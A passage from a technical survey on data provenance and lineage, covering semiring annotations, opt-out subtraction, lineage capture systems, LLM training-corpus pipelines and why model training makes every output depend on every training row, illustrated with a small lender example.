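| Ben | 0 | yes | B and not C |
| Cho | 1 | no | |
| Ben and Cho | 0.5 | yes | B and C |

The refusal has the provenance (B and not C) or (B and C), which simplifies to B. The lender therefore refuses the applicant exactly when Ben's row is in the training set, whether or not Cho's row is. In tokens, the refusal requires a2, o2 and at least one of c2 and c3. The lineage of the score had seven rows, but three of them do not affect the decision. With a scoring rule this simple, provenance also gives the influence of each row on the refusal.

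The drawback is that a group of n rows has 2ⁿ − 1 selections. Sen and colleagues give faster algorithms for some cases of counts, sums, minimums and maximums. But they also prove that for some fixed queries, even deciding whether any selection satisfies the condition is NP-complete.

### Opt-outs and other subtractions

Lineage and witnesses both failed on the lender's opt-out rule, which subtracts objections from outcomes. Semirings have no subtraction, but most semirings used for provenance can be extended with an operation called *monus*, written ⊖. For counts, a ⊖ b is a − b, or 0 if that would be negative. For true and false values, it is "a and not b".

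With true and false, this works well. Dov's annotation is o4 ⊖ n1, or "o4 and not n1", so Dov is out as long as the objection n1 stands and comes back if it goes. In the nested case, Ben objected (call the token n2) and then withdrew the objection (w1). Ben's annotation is

o2 ⊖ (n2 ⊖ w1) = o2 and (w1 or not n2).

If someone deletes the withdrawal, w1 becomes false and Ben drops out of the results. Neither the lineage nor the minimal witnesses of Ben's result contained the withdrawal row.

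Polynomials give the wrong answer here. Their monus subtracts term by term, and o4 has no n1 term to subtract from, so o4 ⊖ n1 is o4. Setting every token to 1 then gives 1, which puts Dov in the training set despite the objection. Setting the tokens to 1 before subtracting gives 1 ⊖ 1 = 0, which is correct. The factorisation theorem therefore doesn't carry over to polynomials with monus. Senellart notes that a most general form still exists, but it consists of expressions with the ⊖ left in place, so the lender has to store "o4 ⊖ n1" without evaluating it.

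Two ways of writing the same subtraction can also give different polynomials. For example, (x + y)·(x ⊖ y) is x² + xy, but multiplying out first gives (x² + xy) ⊖ (xy + y²) = x². An earlier paper had claimed that multiplication distributes over monus for these polynomials, and Sen, Karmakar and colleagues corrected that claim with a computer-checked proof.

Researchers disagree about how subtraction should treat duplicates. If a row appears three times in the first table and once in the second, monus on counts leaves two copies. Amsterdamer and colleagues define difference through aggregation, and under their definition any match removes all three. ProvSQL does the same, in line with SQL's `NOT IN`. For an opt-out, removing every copy is surely right, because a customer who objects once means the objection to cover all of them.

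None of this explains why Dov was missing under the original consent rule, where Dov's polynomial is 0. In 2017, Tannen wrote that it was still unclear how to track negative information for some uses, including missing answers and the effect of inserting new rows.

### Recursive queries

A recursive query reapplies the same rule to its own results. An auditor would use one to list everything that went into a model, such as the upstream artifacts of Olmo 3 Instruct, by finding the model's direct sources, then their sources, and so on.

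Green and colleagues use a table of links between points, with the rule that x leads to y if there is a direct link or if x leads to some z that leads to y. One link, with the token s, goes from d back to d. The annotation v of the result "d leads to d" then has to satisfy

v = s + v².

Substituting the right-hand side into itself over and over gives

v = s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 14s⁵ + ⋯

This sum never ends, so it is a *formal power series* instead of a polynomial. The term 2s³ means that the query can build a trip three times around the loop in two ways, as one round followed by two or as two followed by one. An equation like v = s + v² records the whole series in finite form. Green and colleagues prove a factorisation theorem for these series too, for semirings in which infinite sums are well defined.

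There are infinitely many derivations, but many audit questions don't depend on the number. For example, if the auditor deletes s, v becomes 0. For such questions, Tannen recommends a further law, a + a·b = a, which discards any derivation that uses everything another derivation uses and more. The series then shrinks to s, which is enough for deletions, access levels and the cheapest derivation. In a model's ancestry, a loop probably indicates poor records, since a model version can't be its own ancestor.

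### Size and arbitrary functions

Polynomials can become very large. A product of ten brackets with two tokens each contains only 20 tokens, but it has 1,024 terms when multiplied out. Senellart therefore recommends storing provenance as a *circuit*, a network of + and · operations in which several results can share the same intermediate steps. The choice of representation matters more for recursive queries. According to the slides *PODS 2025 Datalog Circuit* (2025), Deutch, Milo, Roy and Tannen proved in 2014 that for some recursive queries no Boolean formula of polynomial size can represent the provenance faithfully. Circuits of polynomial size do exist under the law a + a·b = a.

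A harder limit for model audits is that the algebra covers only sums and products. Some of machine learning fits within that limit. Suciu points out that a table annotated with real numbers is a matrix, and that a join followed by a projection that adds up the matches is matrix multiplication. But between its matrix multiplications, a neural network also applies functions that are neither sums nor products of their inputs.

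How-provenance fits only one step of training. If a batch consists of Ana, Ben and Cho, and their gradients are g1, g2 and g3, the step uses the sum A⊗g1 + B⊗g2 + C⊗g3, where A, B and C are the annotations of their rows. Setting B to 0 gives the sum without Ben. At the next step, however, the program computes new gradients from weights that already depend on B, so the gradients are no longer fixed values that can be annotated. PrIU, a system for updating regression models after deletions, uses matrix annotations to go beyond one step for some simple models.

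The method of Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, by contrast, accepts any function of a group of rows. In principle, that function could train a model on the rows and return an applicant's score, and the method would then give the exact provenance of a refusal. But the lender would have to train a model on every non-empty selection of rows, which means seven models for a training set of three people and more than a billion for one of thirty.

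## Capturing lineage in databases and data-preparation pipelines

Ordinary database software doesn't compute annotations like a2·o2·(c2 + c3), so a lender that wants them has to add *capture*, the recording of provenance, and decide when it happens. *Eager* capture records provenance while the query runs, which slows down every query, including the many that nobody will ever audit. *Lazy* capture reconstructs provenance when somebody asks for it, so the auditor has to wait, and the reconstruction works only if the old data and the query text still exist.

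### Tracing backwards from a result

Cui and Widom take the lazy route. They prove that a single *tracing query* finds the lineage of a result row for any view that joins and filters tables, drops columns and then aggregates at most once. The tracing query repeats the view's joins and conditions, keeps only the rows in the result row's group, and splits them back into the original tables. The lender's score for x = 2 is an average over a join, so it qualifies. This query finds the consents behind it:

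```sql
SELECT DISTINCT c.*
FROM applicants a
JOIN outcomes o ON o.name = a.name
JOIN consents c ON c.name = a.name
WHERE a.x = 2;
```

The query returns c2, c3 and c4. With `a.*` in place of `c.*`, it returns a2 and a3, and with `o.*`, it returns o2 and o3. These seven rows make up the complete lineage.

Tracing data through a view with several layers of aggregation takes more than one step. Cui and Widom, in *Storing Auxiliary Data for Efficient Maintenance and Lineage Tracing of Complex Views*, use the example of a retailer that lists the cities where its store earns more than $100,000 a month after salaries and expenses. To trace one city, the database first finds that store's subtotals for profit and salaries, and then the individual sales, products and employees behind them. It can recompute the subtotals each time or store them as *auxiliary views*. The retailer could also store the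 joined rows from before an aggregation, or copies of the source tables. Even this small view allows 384 combinations of these choices. Stored tables can make tracing faster, but the database has to update them whenever the source data changes.

Cui and Widom estimate that storing no extra tables can require far more work overall than storing even a fixed, unoptimized selection of them. The stored tables can reduce the total work even if nobody traces lineage, because the database also uses them to keep the main view up to date. These estimates come from a cost model, not from timings on a running database.

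### Rewriting the query

Glavic and Alonso, in *Perm* (2009), attach the provenance to the result itself. Their system, an extension of PostgreSQL, rewrites a query so that each result row comes with the source rows behind it, in extra columns. Perm copies the source rows in full. Arab, Feng and colleagues, in *GProM*, also allow row identifiers, which are easier to read. With the lender's labels as identifiers, the rewritten training query is:

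```sql
CREATE VIEW training_set_prov AS
SELECT DISTINCT a.name, a.x, o.y,
       a.label AS prov_applicants,
       o.label AS prov_outcomes,
       c.label AS prov_consents
FROM applicants a
JOIN outcomes o ON o.name = a.name
JOIN consents c ON c.name = a.name;
```

| name | x | y | prov_applicants | prov_outcomes | prov_consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | a1 | o1 | c1 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | a2 | o2 | c2 |
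| Ben | 2 | 0 | a2 | o2 | c3 |
| Cho | 2 | 1 | a3 | o3 | c4 |

Ben now has two rows, because DISTINCT merges only rows that agree in every column. Each row corresponds to one product in a polynomial, so Ben's two rows together stand for a2·o2·c2 + a2·o2·c3.

Averages need more care. If the database simply averaged y over the new table, Ben's default would count twice. Perm therefore runs the original aggregation on the original data and joins the result to the rewritten table:

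```sql
SELECT s.x, s.score,
       p.prov_applicants, p.prov_outcomes, p.prov_consents
FROM (SELECT x, AVG(y) AS score
      FROM training_set GROUP BY x) s
JOIN training_set_prov p ON p.x = s.x;
```

For x = 2, this returns the score of 0.5 three times, once for each combination of labels. The output is an ordinary table that an auditor can search with SQL. If a branch clerk forged consent c3, the condition `WHERE p.prov_consents = 'c3'` finds every score that the form contributed to.

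Query rewriting can capture provenance eagerly, as when the lender runs the rewritten query on the day of training and saves the output, or lazily, as when an auditor runs it a year later. Perm supports both. GProM, which sits between the user and a database such as Oracle or PostgreSQL, captures provenance only when someone requests it. ProvSQL also rewrites queries, but its extra column holds only a reference to a stored circuit.

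Glavic and Alonso measured how much Perm slowed queries on TPC-H, a standard set of 22 business queries for testing databases, of which Perm could handle 15. Queries run without provenance took at most 25 milliseconds longer than usual. When provenance was computed, the slowdown varied widely. On a 1 GB database, query 6 went from 18 seconds to 36. Query 11 went from under 4 seconds to more than 17 minutes, and its result grew from 1,469 rows to 38.5 million. Query 9, an aggregation over a large join, hadn't finished after 12 hours.

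Queries that subtract one table from another produce especially large lineage output. Perm follows Cui and Widom's definition of lineage, under which every row of the subtracted table contributes to every row of the result. If a query removes people who objected from a training set, leaving three people, and there are 10,000 objections on file, Perm pairs each remaining person with every objection and returns 30,000 rows. Glavic and Alonso attribute this partly to the definition and recommend a narrower one.

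Looking up stored provenance can be slower than computing it on demand. For 1,000 simple selections from a 1 GB database, Perm computed the provenance from scratch in 249 seconds. Trio, a database for uncertain data, took 9,309 seconds to look up provenance it had computed in advance, though some of that time may have been spent handling uncertainty.

### Recording inside the database engine

A rewritten query repeats the same information once for each combination of source rows. *Smoke* (Psallidas and Wu, 2018) avoids this by building lineage capture into the engine that executes the query. For the lender's scores, the engine would record that group x = 1 came from row 1 of the training set and that group x = 2 came from rows 2 and 3. It already groups the rows to compute the averages, so it reuses that structure and only adds lists of row numbers. It also lists the outputs that each input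 row contributed to, so an auditor can find what else a bad row went into.

Even one function call per row to a separate lineage program can make an operation twice as slow. In Smoke, much of the remaining overhead comes from lists that outgrow their allotted memory, and capture overhead falls by up to 60% when group sizes are known in advance. On four TPC-H queries, Smoke's lineage capture added at most 22% to the running time.

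Looking up the lineage of a group then usually took about a millisecond, up to 100,000 times faster than a lazy search through the whole table. The lazy search was faster only for very large groups, because reading a whole table in order is faster than fetching most of its rows out of order. But a lender can't add Smoke to its existing database, because Smoke is a separate research engine that holds its data in memory.

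*Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (Lin, 2024) presents PredTrace, a system that tries to trace lineage quickly without changing the engine. PredTrace describes the result as a condition, such as x = 2, and applies it to the source tables. The applicants table has a column x, so the condition selects a2 and a3. The other two tables have no such column, so a naive version of the method would return all four outcomes and all four consents, making ten rows instead of seven.

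PredTrace can prevent this by saving one intermediate result, here the joined rows, while the original query runs. If the lender saved nothing, PredTrace can still filter the other two tables by the names of the applicants it found, Ben and Cho, which also leaves the correct seven rows.

Lin compared the approaches on TPC-H with 1 GB of data:

| System | Extra cost while the query runs | Time for one lineage question |
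|---|---|---|
| GProM | none | 22 s on average for 20 queries, over 6 hours for the other two |
| PredTrace, with saved results | 35 ms and 4.5 MB on average | 0.23 s on average |
| PredTrace, with nothing saved | none | 3.9 s on average |
| Smoke (four queries only) | 14.5% on average | under 0.1 s |

The row for Smoke is only roughly comparable, because Lin took Smoke's figures from Psallidas and Wu's paper, which used a different engine. When PredTrace saves nothing, it also returns some rows that don't belong in the lineage. It had no false positives on 18 of the 22 queries, but on query 21 the false-positive rate was 80%. The other four queries contain conditions such as "no matching row exists", and opt-out rules take the same form.

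PredTrace with saved results looks like the best trade-off in the table for a lender that expects few audits. However, the lender has to set it up before the query runs and still needs the source tables.

### Why old versions of tables have to be kept

A tracing query, like the lender's view, reads the tables as they are now. If the lender deletes c2 and c3 after Ben withdraws both consents in June, a July query for x = 2 returns only a3, o3 and c4. These are the correct lineage of the July score of 1, but not of the score of 0.5 that led to a refusal in May.

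Overwritten values are more misleading than deleted rows. If a clerk changes only Ben's outcome, from 0 to 1, the query still returns the same seven rows as in May, but their values now average 1. Nothing in the tables shows that o2 ever held a 0.

Eager capture doesn't remove the problem if the system stores only identifiers. The saved record would still list c2, but row c2 would no longer exist. Perm's full copies preserve the old values, but they store the same source rows many times. For example, TPC-H query 1 returns four rows, but its provenance on 1 GB of data has six million rows.

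Cui and Widom had another reason to keep copies. A data warehouse draws on databases that may belong to someone else. By the time anyone traces a result, those databases may be out of reach, difficult to query or no longer consistent with the warehouse.

GProM can reconstruct the provenance of changes as well as queries from two features that many database systems already offer, a history of past table contents and a log of executed statements. It translates past updates into queries and runs them on the tables as they were at the time, a process Arab and colleagues call *reenactment*. An auditor could then see which update changed Ben's outcome from 0 to 1. Arab and colleagues also see a use for this in security. If an attacker takes over a user's account, an investigator could find out what data the account read and which later reports its changes affected. GProM cannot do this for the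 period before the lender turned the history on.

### Pipelines written in Python and Spark

Much data preparation happens outside the database. Data scientists often clean and reshape data with pandas, a Python library for tables, or with Spark, which spreads the work over many machines. Their scripts can apply any function to a table, and the rules for joins and projections don't cover arbitrary functions.

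Titian adds row-level tracing to Spark, both forward and backward, and the debugging tool BigDebug uses Titian to find the record that made a job crash. Lin points out that many such systems are closely tied to one platform and don't adequately cover functions that data scientists write themselves.

Provenance tools for Python record very different things. Vamsa analyzes a script and reports which machine-learning functions it calls, so it helps identify which code ran but not which rows went in. Another tool, mlinspect, replaces library functions with versions that also track the data, so it can show whether a step changed the proportions of, say, men and women or older and younger people. If the lender dropped every application with a blank field, and older applicants left more blanks, mlinspect could show that this reduced their share of the training set.

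Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, found that mlinspect no longer worked with a recent version of Python. An audit may take place years after the training run, so provenance records should be readable without the tool that made them.

#### Provenance for every cell

*Capturing and Querying Fine-grained Provenance of Preprocessing Pipelines in Data Science* (Chapman, Missier and colleagues, 2021) sorts common preparation steps into three groups: those that remove rows or columns, those that add them, and those that change values in place. Each type of step has a template that relates its output cells to its input cells. As the pipeline runs, the paper's library fills in the templates and stores the result in PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance. The records show which cells a new cell derives from, which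 operation generated it, and which cells an operation deleted.

The deletion records show why a row is missing, which lineage can't. Because there is a record for each deleted cell, an auditor can find the step that removed an applicant. The records wouldn't have helped with Dov, who was dropped at a join, because Chapman and colleagues left joins for future work.

They compared their method with the common practice of adding a few logging calls to the script by hand. Only 4 of their 12 types of provenance question could be answered from such logs, while all 12 could be answered from the cell-level records. But capturing this much detail takes far more time and storage. One of their test pipelines prepares census data on 32,561 people and takes about 8 seconds without capture. Capturing a single step, which turns seven columns of categories into many columns of zeros and ones, added 386 seconds.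 The provenance of the whole pipeline took up 3.8 GB.

#### Provenance for every row, held in memory

Belhajjame and colleagues cut that cost by recording rows and working out the cells later. Their system, TensProv, describes each operation with a *binary tensor*, a grid of zeros and ones with one dimension for the output table and one for each input table. Suppose the lender has already joined applicants with outcomes and now joins the result with the consents. The output has four rows and so does each input, which gives a grid of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. Four of them contain a 1:

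| Output row | Row from applicants and outcomes | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | c1 |
| 2 | Ben | c2 |
| 3 | Ben | c3 |
| 4 | Cho | c4 |

TensProv stores only the positions of the ones, with links for looking up any row without scanning the list. Dov's row is in none of the four positions, so the auditor can see that this join dropped it. To trace through a whole pipeline, the system follows the links from one operation's tensor to the next.

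A short string of bits per operation is enough to track the columns. If the joined table has the columns name, x, y and form, and the pipeline drops the last one, the string is 1110. The system combines the row positions with this string to trace individual cells.

When pandas filters a table, the remaining rows keep their original row numbers, so TensProv can read the lineage from those numbers. Before a join, TensProv adds an identifier to every input row, and the join carries the identifiers into its output. This avoids the method used by Chapman and colleagues' library, which compares the table before and after each step.

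On the census pipeline, TensProv needed about 10 MB, compared with about 4 GB for the older library, and capture took less than two seconds. It also handled a join of 2.4 million rows with 2.6 million, which the older library couldn't complete. The provenance for that join took up 14.6 MB. Most provenance questions took milliseconds to answer. TensProv achieves part of the saving by inferring what happened to each cell instead of recording it.

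The inference can miss rows that contributed to a value. Suppose Cho's x is missing and the pipeline fills in the average of the other three applicants, 1.33. TensProv links Cho's new row only to Cho's old row, although the value came from Ana, Ben and Dov. Belhajjame and colleagues call such operations *contextual* and keep the entire input table so that the system can recompute the value. But an auditor who read only the links would wrongly conclude that Ben's data had no part in Cho's row.

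TensProv also serves developers who are still working on a pipeline. Belhajjame and colleagues suggest using it to confirm that every row of the output comes from people who gave consent, which is the same problem the lender has. TensProv keeps everything in memory, so for an audit the lender would have to save the tensors to disk along with the data they refer to.

Lazy capture can also work for such scripts. Lin tested PredTrace on 70 real pandas pipelines from public notebooks. In 65, it needed no saved results and so added nothing to the running time, and in the other five it added less than a second. A simple eager method, which carried the source row numbers along in an extra column, added up to 60 seconds.

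### Building a corpus for a language model

The training data of a large language model also comes out of a pipeline, one that starts from web pages instead of loan records. Take five pages:

| Label | Page |
|---|---|
| w1 | a mortgage guide on a bank's website |
| w2 | a copy of that guide on a news site |
| w3 | spam |
| w4 | a forum thread about loans |
| w5 | a short article on interest rates |

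A *crawl* downloads the pages and stores each with its address and the time of the download, so row-level lineage starts with a recorded source for each page. The page at that address can change the next day, so the developer also has to keep the downloaded copy, just as the lender has to keep old table versions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that, for a model trained on a crawl, the list of addresses matters less than whether the developer obtained the content lawfully and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal data. Those questions may matter more, but an auditor can hardly check the rights to a page without knowing which page it was.

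Next, the developer *filters* the pages. A rule such as "drop pages in which one phrase makes up half the text" removes w3 and leaves the others unchanged. This is an ordinary selection, and it preserves lineage if each page keeps its label. To explain later why a page is missing, the developer also needs a list of the rejected pages and the rule that removed each one.

*Deduplication* keeps one copy of the guide, say w1, and deletes w2. The remaining text should be annotated w1 + w2 because it has two possible sources, like Ben's training row with its two consents. If the software records only w1, the developer will wrongly expect that removing w1 removes the text. When the bank asks for its guide to be removed and the developer rebuilds the corpus without w1, the new corpus will contain the copy from w2.

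Near-duplicates are harder to handle than exact copies. Suppose page A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. Deduplication software may group all three and keep only A. If someone then removes B from the input, the software will keep C too, because only B linked it to A. Whether C is in the corpus therefore depends partly on A, a page with little of the same text. The label on each surviving page still gives the correct source of its text, but the developer needs the full list of groups to predict the effect of a removal.

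The developer then *mixes* sources, often by repeating some and sampling others. If the forum text goes in three times, the thread's annotation becomes 3·w4. This step also preserves lineage if the developer records which pages the program sampled. The random seed can replace that record only if the developer also keeps the exact code and the original order of the files.

*Tokenization* converts each document into its own list of numbers, each of which stands for a word or a fragment of one, so the step doesn't mix rows. These text tokens are unrelated to provenance tokens. But a long file of numbers has no natural place for labels, so the link to the web page is lost unless the developer keeps a separate index of where each document begins. Strictly speaking, every list also depends on the text that the developer used to choose the vocabulary of fragments.

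Finally, the developer *packs* the documents into sequences of equal length for training. Suppose w1 has 6 text tokens, w4 has 9 and w5 has 5. If each sequence holds 10 text tokens and each document goes in once, the first sequence contains all of w1 and the first 4 text tokens of w4, and the second contains the other 5 from w4 and all of w5. A training example can now combine text from several documents, so a record containing only "sequence 1" points to text from two web pages. The developer can preserve row-level lineage until training begins by keeping an index that lists the documents in each sequence and the positions where each piece starts and ends.

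### Filters that are themselves models

Many developers also filter pages with a *classifier*, a small model that scores each page for quality. They train it on examples of good and bad text and keep the pages that score above a threshold. The filter doesn't change the text, so its source is still easy to trace, but explaining why a page is in the corpus is much harder because that depends on the classifier's weights and hence on all of its training examples.

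A similar problem arises in Perm when a query's condition contains another query, and Perm adds rows from the inner query to the provenance. Applied to a classifier with 100,000 training examples, this approach would give every page in the corpus a lineage of 100,001 rows. The list would be correct but almost the same for every page, so it would explain very little about any of them.

A better record separates the two parts. For each page, the developer stores the score, the threshold and the classifier version. For each classifier version, the developer stores a single list of training examples. An auditor can then work out which pages a stricter threshold would have removed. To find out how different training examples would have changed which pages are in the corpus, someone has to retrain the classifier and rescore the pages.

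The records a developer has to keep also depend on the type of threshold. With a fixed threshold, the decision on w4 depends only on w4 and the classifier. If the developer instead keeps the top-scoring tenth of all pages, w4 can drop out because other people published pages that score higher, so the developer has to keep the scores of the rejected pages too.

### Text written by another model

Suppose the developer uses an existing model, G, to rewrite the forum thread w4 as questions and answers, and adds the result to the corpus as s1. A good record of s1 would name w4, the instructions to G, and G's version and settings. If the people who wrote the thread withdraw it, the developer can then find s1 and remove it as well. If the record listed s1 as a new document with no source, the developer could miss it.

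Even the better record is incomplete, because s1 may contain facts and phrases that are not in w4. Those came from G's weights, and so from the data that trained G. The lineage of s1 is therefore w4, the instructions, and the entire lineage of G. If G writes a document without any source text, the document's lineage is the instructions and the entire lineage of G.

Belhajjame and colleagues' data-preparation system can handle new rows that copy or slightly vary existing ones, and it records their origin where it can establish a clear match. Text that a model writes from everything it has learned has no such match. For lineage purposes, the model is a *black-box transformation*, meaning that it has no known structure that would link an output to only some of its inputs.

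If G wrote a million documents, the developer can record G's lineage once and have each document's record point to that entry, much as the results in a provenance circuit share their intermediate steps. That entry may lead to earlier models that wrote or filtered part of G's training data. Such chains help explain the hundreds of upstream artifacts behind Olmo 3 Instruct.

Lineage can often be traced back only a few steps. If the model G belongs to a company that doesn't publish its training data, the developer can record only G's name and version. The developer should then enter "unknown" for what came before, because an auditor could mistake a blank entry for an empty lineage, which would mean that the text depends on no earlier data.

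Some machine-written text also enters the data unnoticed. If G wrote the article on interest rates and a website published it under a person's name, the crawl records w5 as an ordinary page with an address and a date. Both entries are accurate, but neither identifies G as the author.

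## Why training breaks row-level lineage, and how far it can be restored

A developer who labels and indexes the data carefully can trace each row or document up to the start of training. How much of the lineage survives beyond that point depends on what kind of operation training is.

### Dispatchers, aggregators and black boxes

*Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations* (Cui and Widom, 2003) sorts programs by how their outputs relate to their inputs, in order to trace lineage through any kind of program.

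A *dispatcher* processes each input item independently, so running it on one row at a time and pooling the results gives the same output as running it on the whole table. The lineage of an output item is whichever input item produces it when processed alone. The spam filter for the web corpus and a program that scores applicants with a finished model are both dispatchers.

An *aggregator* divides its input into non-overlapping groups, each of which would produce exactly one of the output items if you ran the program on that group alone. The lineage of an output item is the group that produces it. The lender's query for the average outcome at each value of x is an aggregator with two groups of training rows, {Ana} and {Ben, Cho}.

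A *black box* fits neither description, so the lineage of each output is the entire input. Suppose a script sorts the lender's applicants by name and numbers them. Cho is number 3, but would be number 1 if the script ran on Cho's row alone, so the script is not a dispatcher. No grouping of the rows works either. Cho's number depends only on Ana and Ben coming earlier in the alphabet, but the black-box rule conservatively includes Dov's row in the lineage too.

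Training is not a dispatcher, because pooling a model trained on Ana's row with one trained on Ben's doesn't give you the model trained on both. If the finished model counts as a single output item, training meets the definition of an aggregator, with one group that contains every row. If each weight counts as a separate item, training is a black box, because the rows can't be split into groups that each produce one weight. In both cases, the lineage is the whole training set.

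Some programs are black boxes only because nobody has examined them. *Supporting fine-grained database lineage tracking* proposes instrumenting a program's binary code, which can recover finer lineage if the program uses only a few rows for each output. This wouldn't help with training, because anyone can already read the code of an open training program, and that code combines every row with the weights.

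### Why every output depends on every row

For the regression models that they study, Akinwale and Lee (2026), in *ProvQML*, point out that the provenance of a final weight reaches back through all iterations to all training rows. The same reasoning applies to nearly any trained model:

1. Each update reads the current weights.
2. The current weights depend on every earlier batch.
3. Lineage is transitive, so whatever went into an input also went into the output.
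4. The model computes every output from its weights.

The lineage of an output therefore includes every example the program processed before it saved the checkpoint. If the lender refuses two applicants for different reasons, both refusals have the same training lineage. The same is true of a cake recipe and mortgage advice from a single language model.

Training breaks row-level lineage because each update computes its gradients from the current weights, so removing a row also changes the gradients of the rows that come later. How-provenance can represent a single batch's update as a sum with one term per row, and it could do the same for any number of updates if the gradients were fixed.

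Some weights don't depend on every earlier batch, but this does little to narrow an answer's lineage. During fine-tuning, developers often freeze the base model and train only a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*, so the frozen weights don't depend on the fine-tuning data. But the bank's mortgage assistant uses its adapter for every answer, so the bank's transcripts are in the lineage of every answer. The bank could exclude them only for answers that the assistant gave with the adapter switched off.

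Some language models contain many subnetworks, called *experts*, and a router that sends each text token to only a few of them. An expert learns nothing directly from text that the router sends elsewhere. But an answer that used experts 3 and 7 still depends on more than the text that went through those two, because all text trains the router and the layers between the experts, and every expert gets its input from those shared layers. An answer depends only on the text that went through the parts it used only if the parts share nothing, as when a developer trains a separate model for each data source.

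A row can also have a gradient of exactly zero. This happens in support vector machines, which Akinwale and Lee include, when the model already classifies the row correctly by a wide enough margin. If the row's gradient is zero at every step and the program sums the gradients, removing the row leaves the model unchanged. (Akinwale and Lee's program averages them, so removing the row would make each step slightly larger.) An auditor could drop the row from the lineage, but couldn't use the shortened list to predict the effect of removing several rows at once. The row's gradient was zero at the weights the other rows produced, and it may not be zero if some of those rows are removed.

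Rows that contribute almost nothing to a gradient are much more common than rows that contribute exactly zero. In Akinwale and Lee's example of a bank that predicts loan approvals, one customer contributes about −0.0000005 to a total gradient of 288 for the weight on age in the first iteration. Lineage lists this customer in the same way as all the others because it doesn't record how much each row contributes.

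### What the lineage can still rule out

When every output has the same lineage, that lineage can't explain any particular output, but it can rule out data that isn't in it. Dov's loan never entered the training set, so it played no direct part in any refusal, and the auditor has to establish this only once. The order of training can also rule out data. If a news article first appears in a batch at step 40,000, and the developer deployed the checkpoint from step 36,000, the deployed model didn't learn from that copy of the article.

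The lender can also trace the lineage forward. When Ben withdraws both consents, the lender can find which models had Ben's row in their training data. If only two of ten models used the row, the other eight need no further attention.

Comparing two checkpoints can narrow the search for the training data behind a model's behavior. If a language model can't complete a certain phone number at step 1,000 but can at step 2,000, the batches in between must have contributed. They are a good place to look first, but they may not have been enough on their own, because earlier data may have prepared the model to learn from them. In experiments on nanoGPT, a small language model, *Training, learning and inference* (Wang, 2026) found that the same update affected behavior differently when applied to models in different states.

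Showing that a program did not use a row takes a much better record than showing that it did. One entry is enough to show use, but an auditor needs a complete list of the program's sources to rule it out. A single undocumented source makes that conclusion unsafe, and so can a copy of the excluded text from another website.

Developers usually hold back some examples, called *validation data*, to compare versions of a model. These examples never enter a batch, but if a developer trains twenty versions and deploys the one that scores best on them, the validation data helped determine the weights in use. A strict lineage of the deployed model should also include it.

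### Three steps of training by hand

Suppose the lender replaces its averages with a trained model that has a single weight w and predicts wx for an applicant with x loans open. The loss for each training row is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², so its gradient is (wx − y)x. This is w − 1 for Ana, 4w for Ben and 4w − 2 for Cho, which add up to 9w − 3. The program starts from w = 0 and uses all three rows at every step, subtracting 0.1 times the total gradient from w.

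| Step | w before | Ana's gradient | Ben's gradient | Cho's gradient | Total | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 1.32 | −0.68 | −0.03 | 0.333 |

The lender still requires a score of 0.6, so it refuses a new applicant with x = 1, who now scores 0.333. Under the old averages, the same applicant scored 1, and the lineage of that score was Ana's application, outcome and consent. The lineage of the new score also includes Ben and Cho, even though both had x = 2, because all applicants share one weight.

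The table is a complete log of what each row contributed. To find Ben's contribution to the final weight, you multiply his three gradients by −0.1 and add the results, which gives 0 − 0.12 − 0.132 = −0.252. The same calculation gives 0.237 for Ana and 0.348 for Cho, and the three contributions add up to the final weight of 0.333.

Without Ben, w would end only 0.192 higher, not 0.252 higher as one might expect. Training on Ana and Cho alone gives a total gradient of 5w − 3, which takes the weight to 0.3, 0.45 and then 0.525.

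The missing 0.06 comes from the other two rows. Ben's row lowers the weight by 0.12 at step 2. This makes Ana's and Cho's errors larger at step 3, so their gradients raise the weight by 0.135 instead of 0.075, which cancels half of Ben's earlier effect. The log records the extra 0.06 under Ana's and Cho's rows, although it would not have occurred without Ben's.

The log doesn't even put the rows in the right order:

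| Row | Total of logged contributions to w | Change in w if the lender retrains without the row |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.237 | −0.085 |
| Ben | −0.252 | +0.192 |
| Cho | +0.348 | −0.158 |

Cho's row matters most when influence is measured from the log, but Ben's does when it is measured by retraining. Neither figure is enough to determine whether Ben's row is responsible for the refusal, because without it an applicant with x = 1 would score only 0.525 and still not get the loan.

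Longer training makes the discrepancy much larger. After 100 steps, w has settled at one third, where the gradients cancel, but Ben's row still lowers it by 0.133 at every step while the other two rows together raise it by the same amount. Ben's logged contributions then total about −13.2, although removing Ben's row would raise the final weight by only 0.267.

In this model, the correction follows a simple rule, since each further step without Ben halves the effect of his earlier absence. Neural networks have no such rule. Wang applied single updates from nanoGPT's training at an eighth, a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of their actual size. Some effects grew roughly in proportion to the update's size, but others leveled off, accelerated, reversed direction or changed sign.

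#### Why a short explanation is hard to find

Other computations also have a huge lineage but a short explanation. *Explaining outputs in modern data analytics* (Chothia and colleagues, 2016) uses a program that gives connected points in a network the same label. Tracing back from the label of a point B leads to the entire connected part of the network. But one chain of links between A and B is enough to explain why they have the same label, and adding links to the network can't make that explanation wrong.

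You can look for a similarly small set of rows behind a trained model's decision, but training, like the opt-out query, is not monotone, so adding other rows can reverse the decision. For example, an applicant with x = 2 scores 0.666 and gets the loan. Three steps of training on Cho's row alone are enough to produce this decision, with a weight of 0.392 and a score of 0.784. Adding Ben's row lowers the score to 0.496, and the lender refuses the loan. If Ana's row is added as well, the applicant gets the loan again.

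### Logging every contribution in SQL

A database can run the training above by itself, with a recursive query that computes each weight from the last:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE model(step, w) AS (
  SELECT 0, 0.0
  UNION ALL
  SELECT step + 1,
         w - 0.1 * (SELECT SUM((w * x - y) * x) FROM training_set)
  FROM model
  WHERE step < 3
)
SELECT * FROM model;
```

The query returns the weights 0, 0.3, 0.33 and 0.333, but not the individual gradients, because SUM merges them. Akinwale and Lee's system, ProvQML, trains models with queries of this kind and also keeps the gradients. It runs on Spark and supports linear regression, two variants of it that penalize large weights, logistic regression (which predicts a probability) and support vector machines.

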